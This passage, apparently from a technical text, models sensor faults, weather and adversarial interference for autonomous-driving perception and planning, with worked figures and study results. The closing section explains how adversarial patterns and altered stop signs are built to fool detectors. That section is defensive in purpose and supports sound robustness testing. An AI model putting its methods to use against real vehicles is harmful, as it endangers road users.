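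A dirty cover tends to remove distant points first. The light crosses the cover twice, so if the cover lets through a fraction T each way, the echo has T² of its normal strength. Because the echo from a large surface weakens with the square of the distance, the maximum range falls from R to T × R. A cover that passes 70% of the light each way reduces a range of 70 metres to 49 metres. Epsilon could be 1 − T, and p_epsilon would delete every point beyond the new range.

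In crosstalk, a pulse from another car's lidar reaches the receiver before the scanner's own echo and produces a false distance. A simple model of crosstalk replaces each distance, with probability epsilon, by a random value between zero and the maximum range. The false points can look like an obstacle in an empty lane.

Mud or a bent bracket can also block part of the field of view. Here p_epsilon deletes all points within a wedge epsilon degrees wide. This fault is dangerous because a blocked beam produces no return, just like a beam pointed at open sky. Unless the software records which directions are blocked, it may treat the wedge as free space.

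Sensor data can change even without a fault. *t-READi* (2024) points out that a lidar's preset spinning rate cannot suit every driving speed, so its point density varies as the car drives.

### Satellite positioning and inertial sensors

A satellite receiver works out its position from the travel times of radio signals. Delays in the atmosphere and reflections from buildings can shift that position by metres, often in the same direction for some time. An inertial unit measures acceleration and turning rate, and software adds these measurements up to track the car's motion. A common model for a reading from either device is

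z_t = true value + b_t + s × n_t,

where b_t is a bias that may drift slowly, s is the size of the noise, and n_t is a new random number at each moment. Epsilon contains the starting bias, its rate of drift and s. Spoofed satellite signals can produce a similar bias on purpose.

Inertial errors grow because the software keeps adding them up. A constant acceleration bias b causes a position error of ½ × b × t² after t seconds. With b = 0.05 metres per second squared, the error is 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. The position error from independent noise in the acceleration readings grows more slowly, in proportion to t^1.5.

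This growth matters during dropout, when the satellite signal disappears and epsilon is the length of the outage. Suppose the Zoe drives through a straight tunnel at 15 metres per second with a turning-rate bias of 0.1 degrees per second. After 10 seconds its estimated heading is wrong by 1 degree and its estimated position is about 1.3 metres to one side, enough to move a car from the middle of its lane across the line. After 20 seconds the sideways error is about 5.2 metres. A test that samples only outages of a few seconds would miss most of this error.

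### Errors between sensors

Sensors that each work correctly can still record the same object at different positions or times. Misalignment is an error in the recorded angle or position of one sensor relative to another. If a knock turns the lidar by a small angle epsilon, in radians, a point at distance d appears to move sideways by about d × epsilon. One degree is 0.0175 radians, so a point 50 metres away appears to move by about 0.87 metres. This is more than the width of a pedestrian, so the lidar's points land beside the person in the camera image. At 10 metres the error is 0.17 metres. An error in the sensor's recorded position shifts every point by the same amount, regardless of its distance.

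With a time offset, the system combines measurements from different moments as if they were simultaneous. The function pairs the camera image from time t with the lidar scan from time t − epsilon. At 15 metres per second, an offset of 100 milliseconds puts a parked car 1.5 metres from its true position relative to the Zoe. For an oncoming car at the same speed, the error is 3 metres. If the Zoe is also turning at 20 degrees per second, the offset adds an angular error of 2 degrees, or about 1.7 metres at 50 metres. Engineers can distinguish a time offset from misalignment by stopping the car in a street where nothing moves, because only the error from misalignment remains.

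Dropped frames cause a similar error. At the Zoe's 12 images a second, losing three in a row leaves the planner with an image a quarter of a second older than it should be, and a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 3.75 metres in that time. If the software fills the gap by repeating the last image, everything appears to stop. If it skips a missing image but assumes the usual interval, a pedestrian appears to walk at twice the true speed, because two intervals of movement are treated as one.

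### Which errors averaging removes

Averaging several readings is a standard way to reduce sensor error, but it does not reduce a constant bias. If K readings have independent noise of standard deviation s, their average has noise of standard deviation s/√K, so averaging 100 readings reduces the noise to a tenth.

Intermittent faults affect the median less than the average. If one in nine satellite position readings is wrong by 20 metres and the rest are correct, the average is wrong by about 2.2 metres, but the median (the middle value after sorting) is still correct. The median stays close to the true value as long as fewer than half the readings are faulty.

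Many real sensor errors fall between constant bias and independent noise, because each error resembles the one before it. If the correlation between successive errors is 0.9 and falls by the same factor with each further step, averaging 100 readings reduces the noise only as much as averaging about 5 independent ones. *Shift & Drift* (2026) compared the effects of correlated and independent noise on learned planners, although it disturbed the simulated car's motion rather than its sensors. Two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, scored about 10 points lower under noise that drifts over time than under independent noise. A third, CaRL, kept all its scores above 85 under both kinds. It had learned by trial and error with random disturbances, which gave it practice in recovering.

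Averaging also adds delay. The average of ten camera images describes the scene as it was about 0.4 seconds before the latest image, and a car moving at 15 metres per second travels more than 5 metres in that time.

Whether a fault is permanent or occurs independently in each image affects how engineers should read F(epsilon), the average cost. Suppose a fault hides the pedestrian in one image in ten. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in ten consecutive images is one in ten billion. If the fault is permanent and affects one car in ten, those cars miss the pedestrian every time. A test that scores single images gives both faults the same average cost. To tell them apart, engineers have to keep epsilon fixed for a whole drive and measure how the results vary between drives.

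### Replacing one sensor by another

A new camera can shift the input distribution even if it is better than the old one. *Automated Generation of Transformations to Mitigate Sensor Hardware Migration in ADS* (von Stein, Wang and Elbaum, 2024) lists changes companies have made to their cars, such as Waymo's switch to fisheye lenses and Tesla's switch from black-and-white to colour images. Here p_epsilon converts an image from the old camera into one from the new. Epsilon is often just a label for the camera model, with no scale from mild to severe.

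One proposed method for handling a change of camera converts each new image into the one that the old camera would have taken. Engineers mount the two cameras side by side, collect pairs of images, and train a network to do the conversion. The training penalises differences in pixel values between the converted image and the old camera's image. It also penalises differences in the steering angle that the existing driving network chooses for each, so the conversion preserves the details that matter for steering.

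They tested this in a driving simulator on ten unfamiliar stretches of road, each 100 metres long, with 25 runs on each. The four camera changes were a fisheye lens, a shallower depth of focus, a higher resolution and a lower resolution. With 50,000 training images, the car travelled an average of 87.2 to 93.0 metres, depending on the change. Fine-tuning the driving network on images from the new camera gave 71.8 to 82.5 metres. Hand-written conversions from new images to old did nearly as well as the learned ones, averaging 86.9 metres.

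The worst results came from converting the old training images to resemble the new camera's and then retraining the driving network on them. When the new camera had a higher resolution, the car drove only 37 metres. Von Stein and colleagues suggest that the converted images did not match the new camera's real output closely enough. This is again the problem of a wrong p_epsilon, which here undermined the retraining as well as the test.

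Moving the same cameras to another type of car can also cause a large shift. Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, simulated each scene from two sets of six cameras at once. One set was positioned as on a typical sport utility vehicle, and the other as on a subcompact, with cameras 50 centimetres lower and closer together. Traffic, weather and lenses were identical, so only the viewpoint could explain any difference between the two.

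Embacher and colleagues used two sets of camera images, one of them from a subcompact car. They trained six object detectors on one set and tested them on the other. The average detection score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 19.6 points lower than for detectors trained on the matching set. On the subcompact's images, the average error in an object's position grew by 0.34 metres. BEVFormer, which looks up each cell of a fixed ground grid in the camera images, lost about 8 points. StreamPETR, which keeps a list of possible objects and updates their positions, lost about 37. The researchers then used a neural renderer to recreate the training images from the subcompact's viewpoint. Retraining on these reduced the average drop in score on the subcompact's images from 18.5 points to 7.8.

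A change of sensor can affect planning even when the planner stays the same. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) tries to convert the features from an updated perception network into the form that the existing driving policy takes as input. Restoring good driving after a sensor change in CARLA required a more flexible conversion than a linear one.

### Dirt on the lens and errors in calibration

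Recent tests have measured the effect of sensor faults on the planned motion itself. In *PriorEye*, Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini (2026) placed semi-transparent images of real lens dirt over the camera images of a driving benchmark. They compared an existing planner, GTRS-Dense, with a version that also receives old street-level photographs of about the next 100 metres of its route. Dirt on the lens does not affect these photographs. The benchmark combines collisions, lane keeping, progress, comfort and other measures into one score. With clean images, the original planner scored 44.9 and the extended one scored 48.6.

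| Fall in score | Fingerprints | Handprints | Frost | Light mud | Heavy mud | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 10.9% | 10.2% | 22.9% | 5.8% | 53.2% | 20.6% |
| With old photographs | 7.2% | 6.6% | 21.6% | 1.4% | 32.5% | 13.9% |

The photographs help most with heavy mud and hardly at all with frost. The averages depend strongly on the choice of overlays, and without heavy mud they would be 12.5% and 9.2%. Even with the photographs, heavy mud lowers the score by about a third, which is a strong reason to clean the lens.

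Using old photographs also makes the system depend on positioning, because it has to know where it is to retrieve the right ones. Yeon and colleagues tested this by supplying photographs of a place 500 metres away while keeping the camera images clean. The full version of the system has a learned fallback that it can use when the photographs do not fit. Its score fell by 6.8% to 45.3, still slightly above the original planner's. Without the fallback, the score fell by 19.6% to 38.5. An error of 500 metres is easy to notice, but an error of 10 metres would retrieve plausible photographs of another part of the same street, which may be harder to reject.

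In *FlowAD*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated calibration and timing errors in the Zoe's recordings by multiplying the camera parameters and the car's recorded position and orientation by random factors between 0.95 and 1.05. For SparseDrive, an existing planner, the detection score fell from 0.496 to 0.438, and the average distance between the planned and recorded paths rose from 0.58 to 0.65 metres. Their own planner, FlowAD, models how the scene appears to flow past the moving car. Its detection score fell from 0.523 to 0.486, and its average distance from the recorded path rose from 0.52 to 0.56 metres.

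They also counted the frames between a new driving command and the first plan whose position three seconds ahead was within half a metre of the recorded one. For SparseDrive, the calibration error raised this delay from 2.30 frames to 3.22. The test set has 6,019 frames from 150 scenes of 20 seconds, or about two frames a second, so the planner took almost half a second longer to respond. The collision rates are much less informative, because SparseDrive's rose from 0.06% to 0.08%, a difference of about one frame in the whole test set.

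The effect of an error of up to 5% either way depends on the parameter. Changing the focal length by 5% shifts an object by 20 pixels if it is 400 pixels from the image centre, but does not move an object at the centre. Scaling a camera's orientation angle by up to 5% changes an angle of 110 degrees by up to 5.5 degrees, but has no effect on an angle of zero. To model a knock to the front camera, engineers would add a fixed angle to its orientation for the whole drive rather than scale the angle.

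To test timing, Guo and colleagues randomly replaced the current frame with one up to two steps (about one second) old. FlowAD's average path error rose only from 0.52 to 0.53 metres. With image noise, calibration error and old frames together, it reached 0.57 metres. FlowAD may be robust to these errors, but the test is easy because the car was going straight in 88% of the frames, and on a straight road an old image often suggests the same path as a new one. The test is also open loop, so a late reaction has no effect on what happens next.

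Distance from a recorded path is a weak measure of safety. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) found that the planners UniAD and VAD stayed relatively close to the recorded path under sensor faults but did poorly on collisions.

### Closed-loop tests and several faults at once

*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests a simulated car on 36 routes in CARLA with faults in its camera, its lidar or both. The eight camera faults include mud, blur and colour shift, and the five lidar faults include a blocked wedge of the field of view and the loss of distant points. The driving score, which runs from 0 to 100, is the percentage of the route that the car completes multiplied by a penalty for traffic violations.

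TransFuser, an established network that combines both sensors, scored 32.1 with a faulty camera, 36.4 with a faulty lidar and 24.5 with both. The new method scored 42.6, 44.9 and 38.2. It estimates the reliability of each part of each sensor's data and gives unreliable parts less weight before planning, so the system can still use the rest of an image when mud covers one corner. It was trained on the same catalogue of faults used in the tests, although the test routes and random seeds were new.

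A second sensor may not help if the system combines the data badly. A network that gave equal weight to a faulty camera and a healthy lidar scored 14.7, while a network with only the faulty camera scored 18.4. Scores varied by about 6 points between runs, so the difference does not prove that adding the lidar did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

Tao and colleagues draw the camera fault and the lidar fault independently and apply them to every frame of a route. Real faults often share a cause. Spray from a lorry can cover both sensors, and an error in a shared clock can affect every timestamp. If each sensor is faulty 1% of the time and the faults are independent, both are faulty 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each sensor's faults come from a shared cause, both are faulty about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often. *Lost in Fog* instead applies the same type of disturbance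 to all cameras at once. Neither approach measures how often faults coincide on real cars, which engineers need to know to weight the results. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) tests camera and lidar perturbations outside the simulator, but because the researchers choose the perturbations, the tests still don't show how often they occur together.

Faults also change over time. Mud builds up, a bracket slowly loosens, and a cleaning system may restore the view within seconds. To represent this, engineers have to replace the single value epsilon with a path epsilon(t), such as an opacity that rises from 0 to 0.8 over ten minutes. A monitor that only compares each image with the previous one can miss a gradual change. A gradual change also gives the planner time to slow down or stop, which a test with full-strength mud from the first frame does not allow.

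Some systems try to adapt while they drive. The method in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares the position the planner predicted for the car with the position the car reached. It uses the difference, together with the uncertainty of the perception outputs, to adjust about 0.11% of the network's parameters, and keeps an adjustment only if it reduces that difference. When the input was severely disturbed, on average this recovered 36.4% of the lost path accuracy and removed 30.0% of the increase in collisions.

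The method depends on accurate positioning sensors. A constant position bias should largely cancel out of the comparison, because it affects the earlier and later positions equally. A drifting bias would not cancel out, and could teach the planner to follow the drift. Fang and colleagues reset the parameters at the start of each 20-second scene in the Zoe's recordings, so their results don't show what happens when a sensor deteriorates over an hour.

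## Weather, light and other environmental disturbance

Weather alters light before it reaches a sensor, so simulating fog requires the distance to everything in the scene as well as the information about the lens that is enough to simulate a dirty one.

### Fog in a camera image

Fog droplets scatter some of a pedestrian's light out of its path to the camera, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into that path. The standard model combines the two effects at each pixel:

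I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−beta × d).

J is the pixel's value in clear air and I is its value in fog. A is the brightness of the fog itself, and d is the distance in metres to whatever the pixel shows. The transmission t is the fraction of light that arrives unscattered.

The exponential comes from dividing the air into thin layers. A layer of thickness s removes a fraction beta × s of the light entering it, so a fraction (1 − beta × s)^(d/s) remains after d/s layers. This approaches exp(−beta × d) as the layers get thinner. Each layer also adds a little daylight, which the layers nearer the camera weaken, and these contributions sum to A × (1 − t).

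Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance at which t falls to 5%. Setting exp(−beta × V) = 0.05 gives beta = ln(20)/V, or about 3/V. If visibility is 100 metres, beta is about 0.03 per metre, and an object 50 metres away keeps t = exp(−1.5), or about 22%, of its contrast.

Suppose the pedestrian's coat has a pixel value of 20, the wall behind it 45, and both are 50 metres away. With A = 200, the coat becomes 160 and the wall 165. The difference falls from 25 levels to between 5 and 6, and both look pale grey. At 100 metres the difference would be about one level. Some older work defines visibility by a limit of 2% instead of 5%. Under that definition, only 14% of the contrast would remain at 50 metres, so a test report should give beta as well as V.

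Software can reverse the formula by subtracting A × (1 − t) and dividing by t, but the division also multiplies the noise. At 50 metres the factor is about 4.5, so an error of 2 levels becomes 9.

The model assumes daylight and uniform fog, and it applies to raw pixel values. At night the car's headlights make the fog brightest close to the car, so A is no longer constant. The model also needs a distance for every pixel. The Zoe's lidar can supply many of these for its recorded images, and software can estimate the rest. ImageNet-C's fog is a cloud pattern laid over the whole picture without using distances, so a kerb 5 metres away can fade as much as a pedestrian at 50 metres.

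### Fog in a lidar scan

A lidar's light crosses the fog twice, so the echo from a surface at distance d has exp(−2 × beta × d) of its clear-air strength, where beta is the fog's extinction coefficient. When visibility is 100 metres, 5% of the echo is left at 50 metres and 0.25% at 100 metres. The echo also weakens with the square of the distance, as it does in clear air.

The simplest p_epsilon keeps each point with probability exp(−2 × beta × d). If ten points would normally land on the pedestrian at 50 metres, each has a 5% chance of surviving, and the chance that at least one does is about 40%. A more physical version deletes every point whose echo is too weak for the receiver. For a surface that the lidar can just detect at R metres in clear air, the greatest range d in fog satisfies

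d × exp(beta × d) = R.

The Zoe's 70-metre range therefore falls to about 29 metres. A lidar would need a clear-air range of about 224 metres to detect the same kind of surface at 50 metres in this fog, and 2,000 metres to detect it at 100 metres. The two versions can therefore give different results for the pedestrian, because random deletion sometimes leaves a point on the coat, while the physical version removes every point unless part of the clothing reflects strongly.

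Fog also produces false points. Droplets reflect some light straight back, and those nearest the scanner return the most because their echoes travel the shortest distance. If the fog's echo is stronger than the pedestrian's, the lidar may report a surface a few metres ahead. A simple function simulates this by replacing some of the lost points with false ones, at distances drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/(2 × beta), or about 17 metres here. In real fog, false points tend to be even closer. They can make a planner brake unnecessarily, but a filter that removes scattered points near the car could also remove the few that come from a child.

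### One value of beta for every sensor

Most fog droplets are larger than the wavelengths that cameras and car lidars use, so the extinction coefficient beta is nearly the same for both. The fraction of the lidar echo that survives is then the square of the fraction of camera contrast that survives.

| Visibility | Camera contrast left at 50 m | Lidar echo left at 50 m | Camera contrast left at 100 m | Lidar echo left at 100 m |
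|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 47% | 22% | 22% | 5% |
| 100 m | 22% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.0006% |

A fog test should therefore use beta as its only epsilon and apply the same value to the images and the lidar scan together. The same function should include radar, although fog hardly changes radar data because radar wavelengths are much longer than the droplets.

Perturbing each sensor separately loses this link. Suppose clear air and three densities of fog are equally likely. The camera misses the pedestrian only in the densest fog, and the lidar misses them in the two densest. With one beta for both sensors, both miss the pedestrian a quarter of the time. If a test program draws the fog for each sensor separately, both miss the pedestrian only an eighth of the time. Some of the resulting scenes can't exist, such as those that pair a clear image with a foggy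 scan, and a system that combines sensors does well on them because one sensor seems unaffected.

Using the same severity level for both sensors solves the problem only if each level stands for the same beta in both. An image generator can also add fog to a clear photograph from a written instruction, but the resulting image does not correspond to a known value of beta.

### Rain, snow, low sun and darkness

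Rain weakens light much less than fog does, because the same amount of water forms fewer and larger drops. In heavy rain of 25 millimetres an hour, beta is about 0.002 per metre. At 50 metres the camera keeps about 90% of its contrast and the lidar about 81% of its echo. Most of the harm comes from streaks, drops on the glass, spray from other vehicles and reflections from the road. A drop falling at 8 metres per second moves 8 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, this produces a streak 40 pixels long if the drop is 2 metres away and 4 pixels long if it is 20 metres away.

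Snowflakes fall more slowly than raindrops and cover more of the image. A test program can add them with the formula for dirt on the lens, but the pattern must move from frame to frame, because taking the median of several frames removes most flakes but no dirt. Flakes also cause false points in lidar data. Snow on the ground hides lane markings and kerbs from every sensor, even when the air and lens are clear.

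Low sun adds stray light to the image, and the camera responds by shortening its exposure. A simple function is

p_epsilon(x) = clip(k × (x + epsilon × g), 0, 255),

where g is a pattern that is brightest around the sun and k, which is below 1, is the cut in exposure. If k = 0.4, the 25 levels between coat and wall shrink to 10. Near the sun, both reach 255 and the coat disappears. The sun's height also changes the scene itself. At 10 degrees above the horizon, a pedestrian 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow about 10 metres long, which can look like an object or a lane edge.

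A realistic function for simulating darkness in camera images needs the noise model from the previous section. On an unlit road it also needs the distance to each object, because a pedestrian at 50 metres receives a quarter of the headlight that reaches one at 25 metres. Multiplying the whole image by 0.4 reproduces neither the noise nor the effect of distance. Darkness hardly affects a lidar, which supplies its own light, so a lidar is a good backup for a camera at night. It is a poor backup in fog, so darkness and fog test a system with both sensors quite differently.

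### Grip, wind and other road users

All the formulas so far alter what the sensors record. Some weather also changes how the car responds to a command. A simulator calculates the car's next state as s′ = h(s, u), where s is the current state and u is the command. On a wet or icy road, h also depends on epsilon, and no change to the images can represent that.

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculate how far a car travels while stopping. At a speed of v kilometres per hour, with reaction time r in seconds and friction coefficient f, the stopping distance in metres is

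v × r / 3.6 + v² / (250 × f).

For a car travelling at 30 miles per hour and a reaction time of one second, they find a stopping distance of 25.84 metres on dry asphalt (friction coefficient f = 0.75) and 50.72 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). In both cases the car covers 13.4 metres before it brakes, but its braking distance triples on wet asphalt. Their value of f for wet asphalt is pessimistic. They give a range of 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy roads, and f = 0.5 would reduce the total to about 32 metres.

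They use this distance to judge object detectors. The detectors' average confidence that a stop sign is present has to pass a threshold while the car still has room to stop. In tests with five detectors, mostly in the CARLA simulator, fog and low sun did the most harm, and the harm grew with distance. Fog and a wet road therefore compound each other, because the wet road lengthens the stopping distance and the detector has to recognise the sign from farther away. When visibility is 100 metres, the sign keeps 46% of its contrast at the dry stopping distance but only 22% at the wet one. A detector that passes in fog on a dry road may fail in the same fog on a wet road, even though its accuracy at each distance has not changed.

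Water on a road reduces grip and also changes the sensor data. The wet surface mirrors headlights, and smooth water reflects the lidar's beam away from the car, so part of the road is missing from the scan. A simulation should therefore use one water-depth parameter to change the camera image, the lidar scan and the tires' grip together.

Wind can shift a camera's images even though it is invisible. An aircraft approaching a runway at 70 metres per second in a crosswind of 10 metres per second has to point about 8 degrees into the wind to stay on course, so a camera fixed to its nose shows the runway well off centre. A simulator that models the wind and the aircraft's motion would reproduce this shift, but adding pixels to a recording from a calm day would not.

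Bad weather also changes what other people do. Drivers slow down and leave longer gaps, and pedestrians hurry across the road with their hoods up. Even low sun, which has no effect on grip, can stop another driver from seeing the Zoe. When a test program adds fog to a recording, the traffic still moves as it did in clear air. This open-loop test measures only the effect of appearance, so it is useful for finding weaknesses in perception but is far from a full test of driving in fog.

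### Does synthetic weather stand in for real weather?

Synthetic weather can be useful in training without being realistic, but any error in p_epsilon carries over into a test result. Agnihotri and colleagues provide the most direct check. They took clear-weather photographs from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from 50 cities in Germany and nearby countries, and real bad-weather photographs of similar streets from ACDC. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, such as road or person, divided by their combined area and averaged over the classes.

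A network's worst score over the 15 artificial corruptions predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its average score did. The correlations were similar for two other measures of accuracy.

The corruption functions partly explain the weak correlations for night and fog. The standard brightness corruption makes images lighter, so there was little reason to expect it to match real night, and the artificial fog does not vary with distance. Agnihotri and colleagues plan to add corruptions that account for depth. The study includes no artificial rain, so it has no direct comparison for rain.

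Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between networks that a straight-line prediction explains. This share is 75% for snow, 58% for the overall average, 12% for fog and 7% for brightness and night. If the networks' scores in real fog had a standard deviation of 8 points, a prediction from artificial fog would have a typical error of about 7.5 points, only slightly better than the 8 points from guessing the average every time.

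A test can also rank networks correctly without predicting how far their scores will fall. For example, three networks might score 70, 65 and 60 in clear weather, 50, 45 and 40 in artificial fog, and 30, 25 and 20 in real fog. The artificial and real fog scores have a correlation of 1, but each network loses 20 points in artificial fog and 40 in real fog. Agnihotri and colleagues rightly limit their conclusion to "relative analysis" in one caption, but their abstract recommends synthetic corruptions for robustness testing in general.

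General quality may account for part of the correlation. The networks range from early to recent designs, and better networks tend to do better on everything. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same research group, covers 76 segmentation networks and 61 object detectors. It reports some correlation between a segmentation network's ordinary accuracy and its worst score under corruption, although robustness has improved more slowly than accuracy over the years. A stricter test would check whether scores under synthetic weather predict real-weather scores better than clear-weather scores do. Without that comparison, the overall correlation of 0.759 is weak evidence that the corruptions resemble weather, though it is still useful for choosing between networks.

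### Planning in simulated weather

Segmentation scores measure only perception. To test planning, researchers have used nuScenes-C, a version of the nuScenes validation recordings with 27 kinds of corruption at five severity levels. *GraphWorld* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2026) and *DIVER* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) both test planners on its snow, rain and fog. GraphWorld models how nearby road users affect the car. DIVER proposes several distinct trajectories and learns from rewards for safety and variety. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that would hit another road user's recorded position, averaged here over checks at one, two and three seconds.

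| Planner | Clear | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.08% | 0.30% | 0.31% | 0.36% |
| MomAD | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.18% | 0.19% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08% | 0.24% | 0.20% | 0.18% |
| GraphWorld | 0.08% | 0.17% | 0.16% | 0.17% |
| DIVER | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.16% | 0.15% |

The planners perform almost equally in clear weather, but SparseDrive does about twice as badly as the best ones in snow, rain and fog. Both papers report identical weather figures for SparseDrive, MomAD and DiffusionDrive at every time step. The papers share a first author and several co-authors, so this agreement is not an independent replication.

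SparseDrive's clear-weather collision rate is less certain. Both papers report 0.08%, but another table in the *GraphWorld* paper reports 0.10% for the same three-second horizon, and the experiments with FlowAD in the previous section gave 0.06%. Fog therefore multiplies the rate by 3.6, 4.5 or 6, depending on the baseline. The absolute rise, 0.26 to 0.30 percentage points, varies much less, so it is the better figure to quote.

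These rates are also based on few events. In 6,019 frames, 0.08% is about 5 frames and 0.36% is about 22. GraphWorld and DIVER differ by about one frame in fog, which is too little to show which is better. The *GraphWorld* paper calls its planner the most robust in bad weather of those it compares, but it leaves out DIVER, whose published rates are equal or lower.

Neither paper's description of the test specifies which severity level was used or whether the result is an average over all five. The table therefore gives F(epsilon) for an unknown epsilon. Readers can use it to compare planners, but not to work out how much fog SparseDrive tolerates, because the 0.36% could belong to light mist or dense fog. The tests are also open loop, with clear-weather traffic and normal grip. Collision rate at least does not penalise a planner merely for slowing down in fog.

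### The investigation of Tesla's driver assistance

NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in October 2024, after reports of four of the nine crashes mentioned earlier. The alleged defect is the software's failure to detect that its view has deteriorated and to warn the driver properly, rather than poor driving in fog or glare in general.

Tesla began removing radar from its system in mid-2021 and, according to NHTSA's March 2026 summary, introduced software at that time to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. In June 2024 Tesla reported a fatal crash from November 2023, and the next day it started work on an update to this software. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses that happened in similar conditions. In each of them, the system lost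 track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A warning helps only if the driver has time to react to it. Vassilev and colleagues give human reaction times of 0.5 to 2 seconds. At 100 kilometres per hour, a driver who needs 2 seconds travels about 56 metres before braking.

NHTSA's letter *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. The agency notes that wipers may deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure compensation with light shining into the camera. A perturbation function used in testing should therefore represent the image that remains after the car has used such remedies.

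The letter asks Tesla for the greatest distance at which its system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with the visibility or fog density for each figure. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage. With these data, engineers could plot performance against a physical epsilon such as beta, which they cannot do with the nuScenes-C results.

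Tesla has said publicly that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare, and the agency has asked for the supporting tests and which cars have it. Access to the raw counts could preserve detail that later image processing would clip, but not detail lost when the sensor itself saturates. The agency also wants all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone does not show that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

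The nine crashes alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate. The letter requests monthly mileage by driving mode but not by weather, so even a full answer would not show how far the cars drove in fog or glare. The count may also be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have prevented the agency from identifying some crashes.

The case was still open when the agency sent its letter. Electrek (2026) reports that the case covers about 3.2 million vehicles and that Tesla had until 12 August to respond. The case is now in engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall.

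## Adversarial interference

An attacker chooses epsilon to raise the cost, usually with some knowledge of the system, so even very rare failures matter. Suppose one in 10,000 ways of altering a stop sign makes the Zoe miss it. If alterations occurred at random, these failures would hardly change the average cost F. But an attacker who tries 10,000 random alterations in a simulator has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it repeatedly. In *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence*, Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers cannot dismiss such an input as a rare corner case once someone has found it.

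### The attacker's knowledge, access and limits

Let A be the set of changes that the attacker is able to make. For an input x, the attacker's problem is

max over epsilon in A of C(f(p_epsilon(x))).

An attacker who wants a particular outcome, such as a right turn, replaces C with a score for how close the output comes to that outcome. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) uses a common notation for the same problem, in which epsilon is the largest allowed change, ||x − x′|| ≤ epsilon, rather than the change itself.

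An attacker who knows more about the network can search more effectively for changes to the input that cause errors. In the white-box setting, they know the network's structure and weights, so they can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel value affects the output. Suppose that changing any one pixel value by one level moves the output by 0.001, up for some pixels and down for others. Changing all three million values in an image by one level at random typically moves the output by about 1.7, because most of the effects cancel. If the attacker chooses the direction of each change so that the effects add up, the output moves by 3,000. Real networks are only roughly linear, and only for small changes, but the example explains how a pattern too faint to see can do far more harm than random noise of the same size.

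In the black-box setting, the attacker does not know the target's weights. They can develop the input change on a public network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

The effect of an attack also depends on the attacker's access. An attacker inside the car's software can change every pixel or construct errors directly at the planner's input, but could probably also interfere with the steering. A physical attacker outside the car can change only part of the scene, and only in ways that passers-by will not find suspicious. *Off the Rails* (2026) compares digital and physical attacks on GTRS-Dense, the planner from the lens-dirt tests. A patch placed in the scene lowered the planner's score on recorded drives by at most 3.3%, but digital changes to the images did substantial damage. The paper attributes the patch's small effect to the limits on the patch rather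 than to a robust planner.

### Working from many distances and angles

A physical alteration has to work while the car moves. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 0.75 metres wide covers 15 pixels at 50 metres and 75 pixels at 10 metres. A fine pattern that fools the detector at 10 metres blurs into a faint tint at 50. The attacker therefore looks for one epsilon that works on average over the viewing conditions v, which include distance, angle, light and printing errors:

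max over epsilon in A of E[C(f(p_epsilon(x, v)))], where E is the average over v.

A physical attack has the same form as max over epsilon of F(epsilon), with different views of one object as the inputs. The attacker can't fit a new change to each image, which is one reason physical attacks are weaker than digital ones.

A patch that works well on average may still fail, because one clear view of the sign can be enough for the car to recognize it. Sun, Li and colleagues (*Beyond Crash*, 2026) therefore design patches for the worst background and sensor conditions instead of the average ones.

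### PARAPET and the five-number stop sign

PARAPET, the tool that Molina-Markham and colleagues built, tests whether a car with a camera-based detector recognises an altered stop sign in time to brake. Their attacker has no access to the car's computer but knows the weights of its detector, Faster R-CNN, because that network is public. The attacker can put a computed pattern on the sign and mount it slightly askew, but cannot change its octagonal shape. Five numbers describe the result:

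epsilon = (strength, height, roll, pitch, yaw).

Strength is a setting of the method that computes the pattern, and lower values make the pattern more conspicuous but more reliable. Height is the sign's deviation from the standard mounting height. Roll turns the sign like a steering wheel, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and yaw turns it to the left or right. Here p_epsilon is a simulator that draws the street with the altered sign in it. The attacker only has to search over these five parameters, even though the images have millions of pixel values.

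The defense under test compares the outputs of Faster R-CNN and a second detector, YOLOv3, and uses satellite positioning and a map to check where stop signs should be. Simulated drives without an attacker establish the normal pattern of agreement. If the readings fit an attack better than this pattern, the system alerts the driver and disengages.

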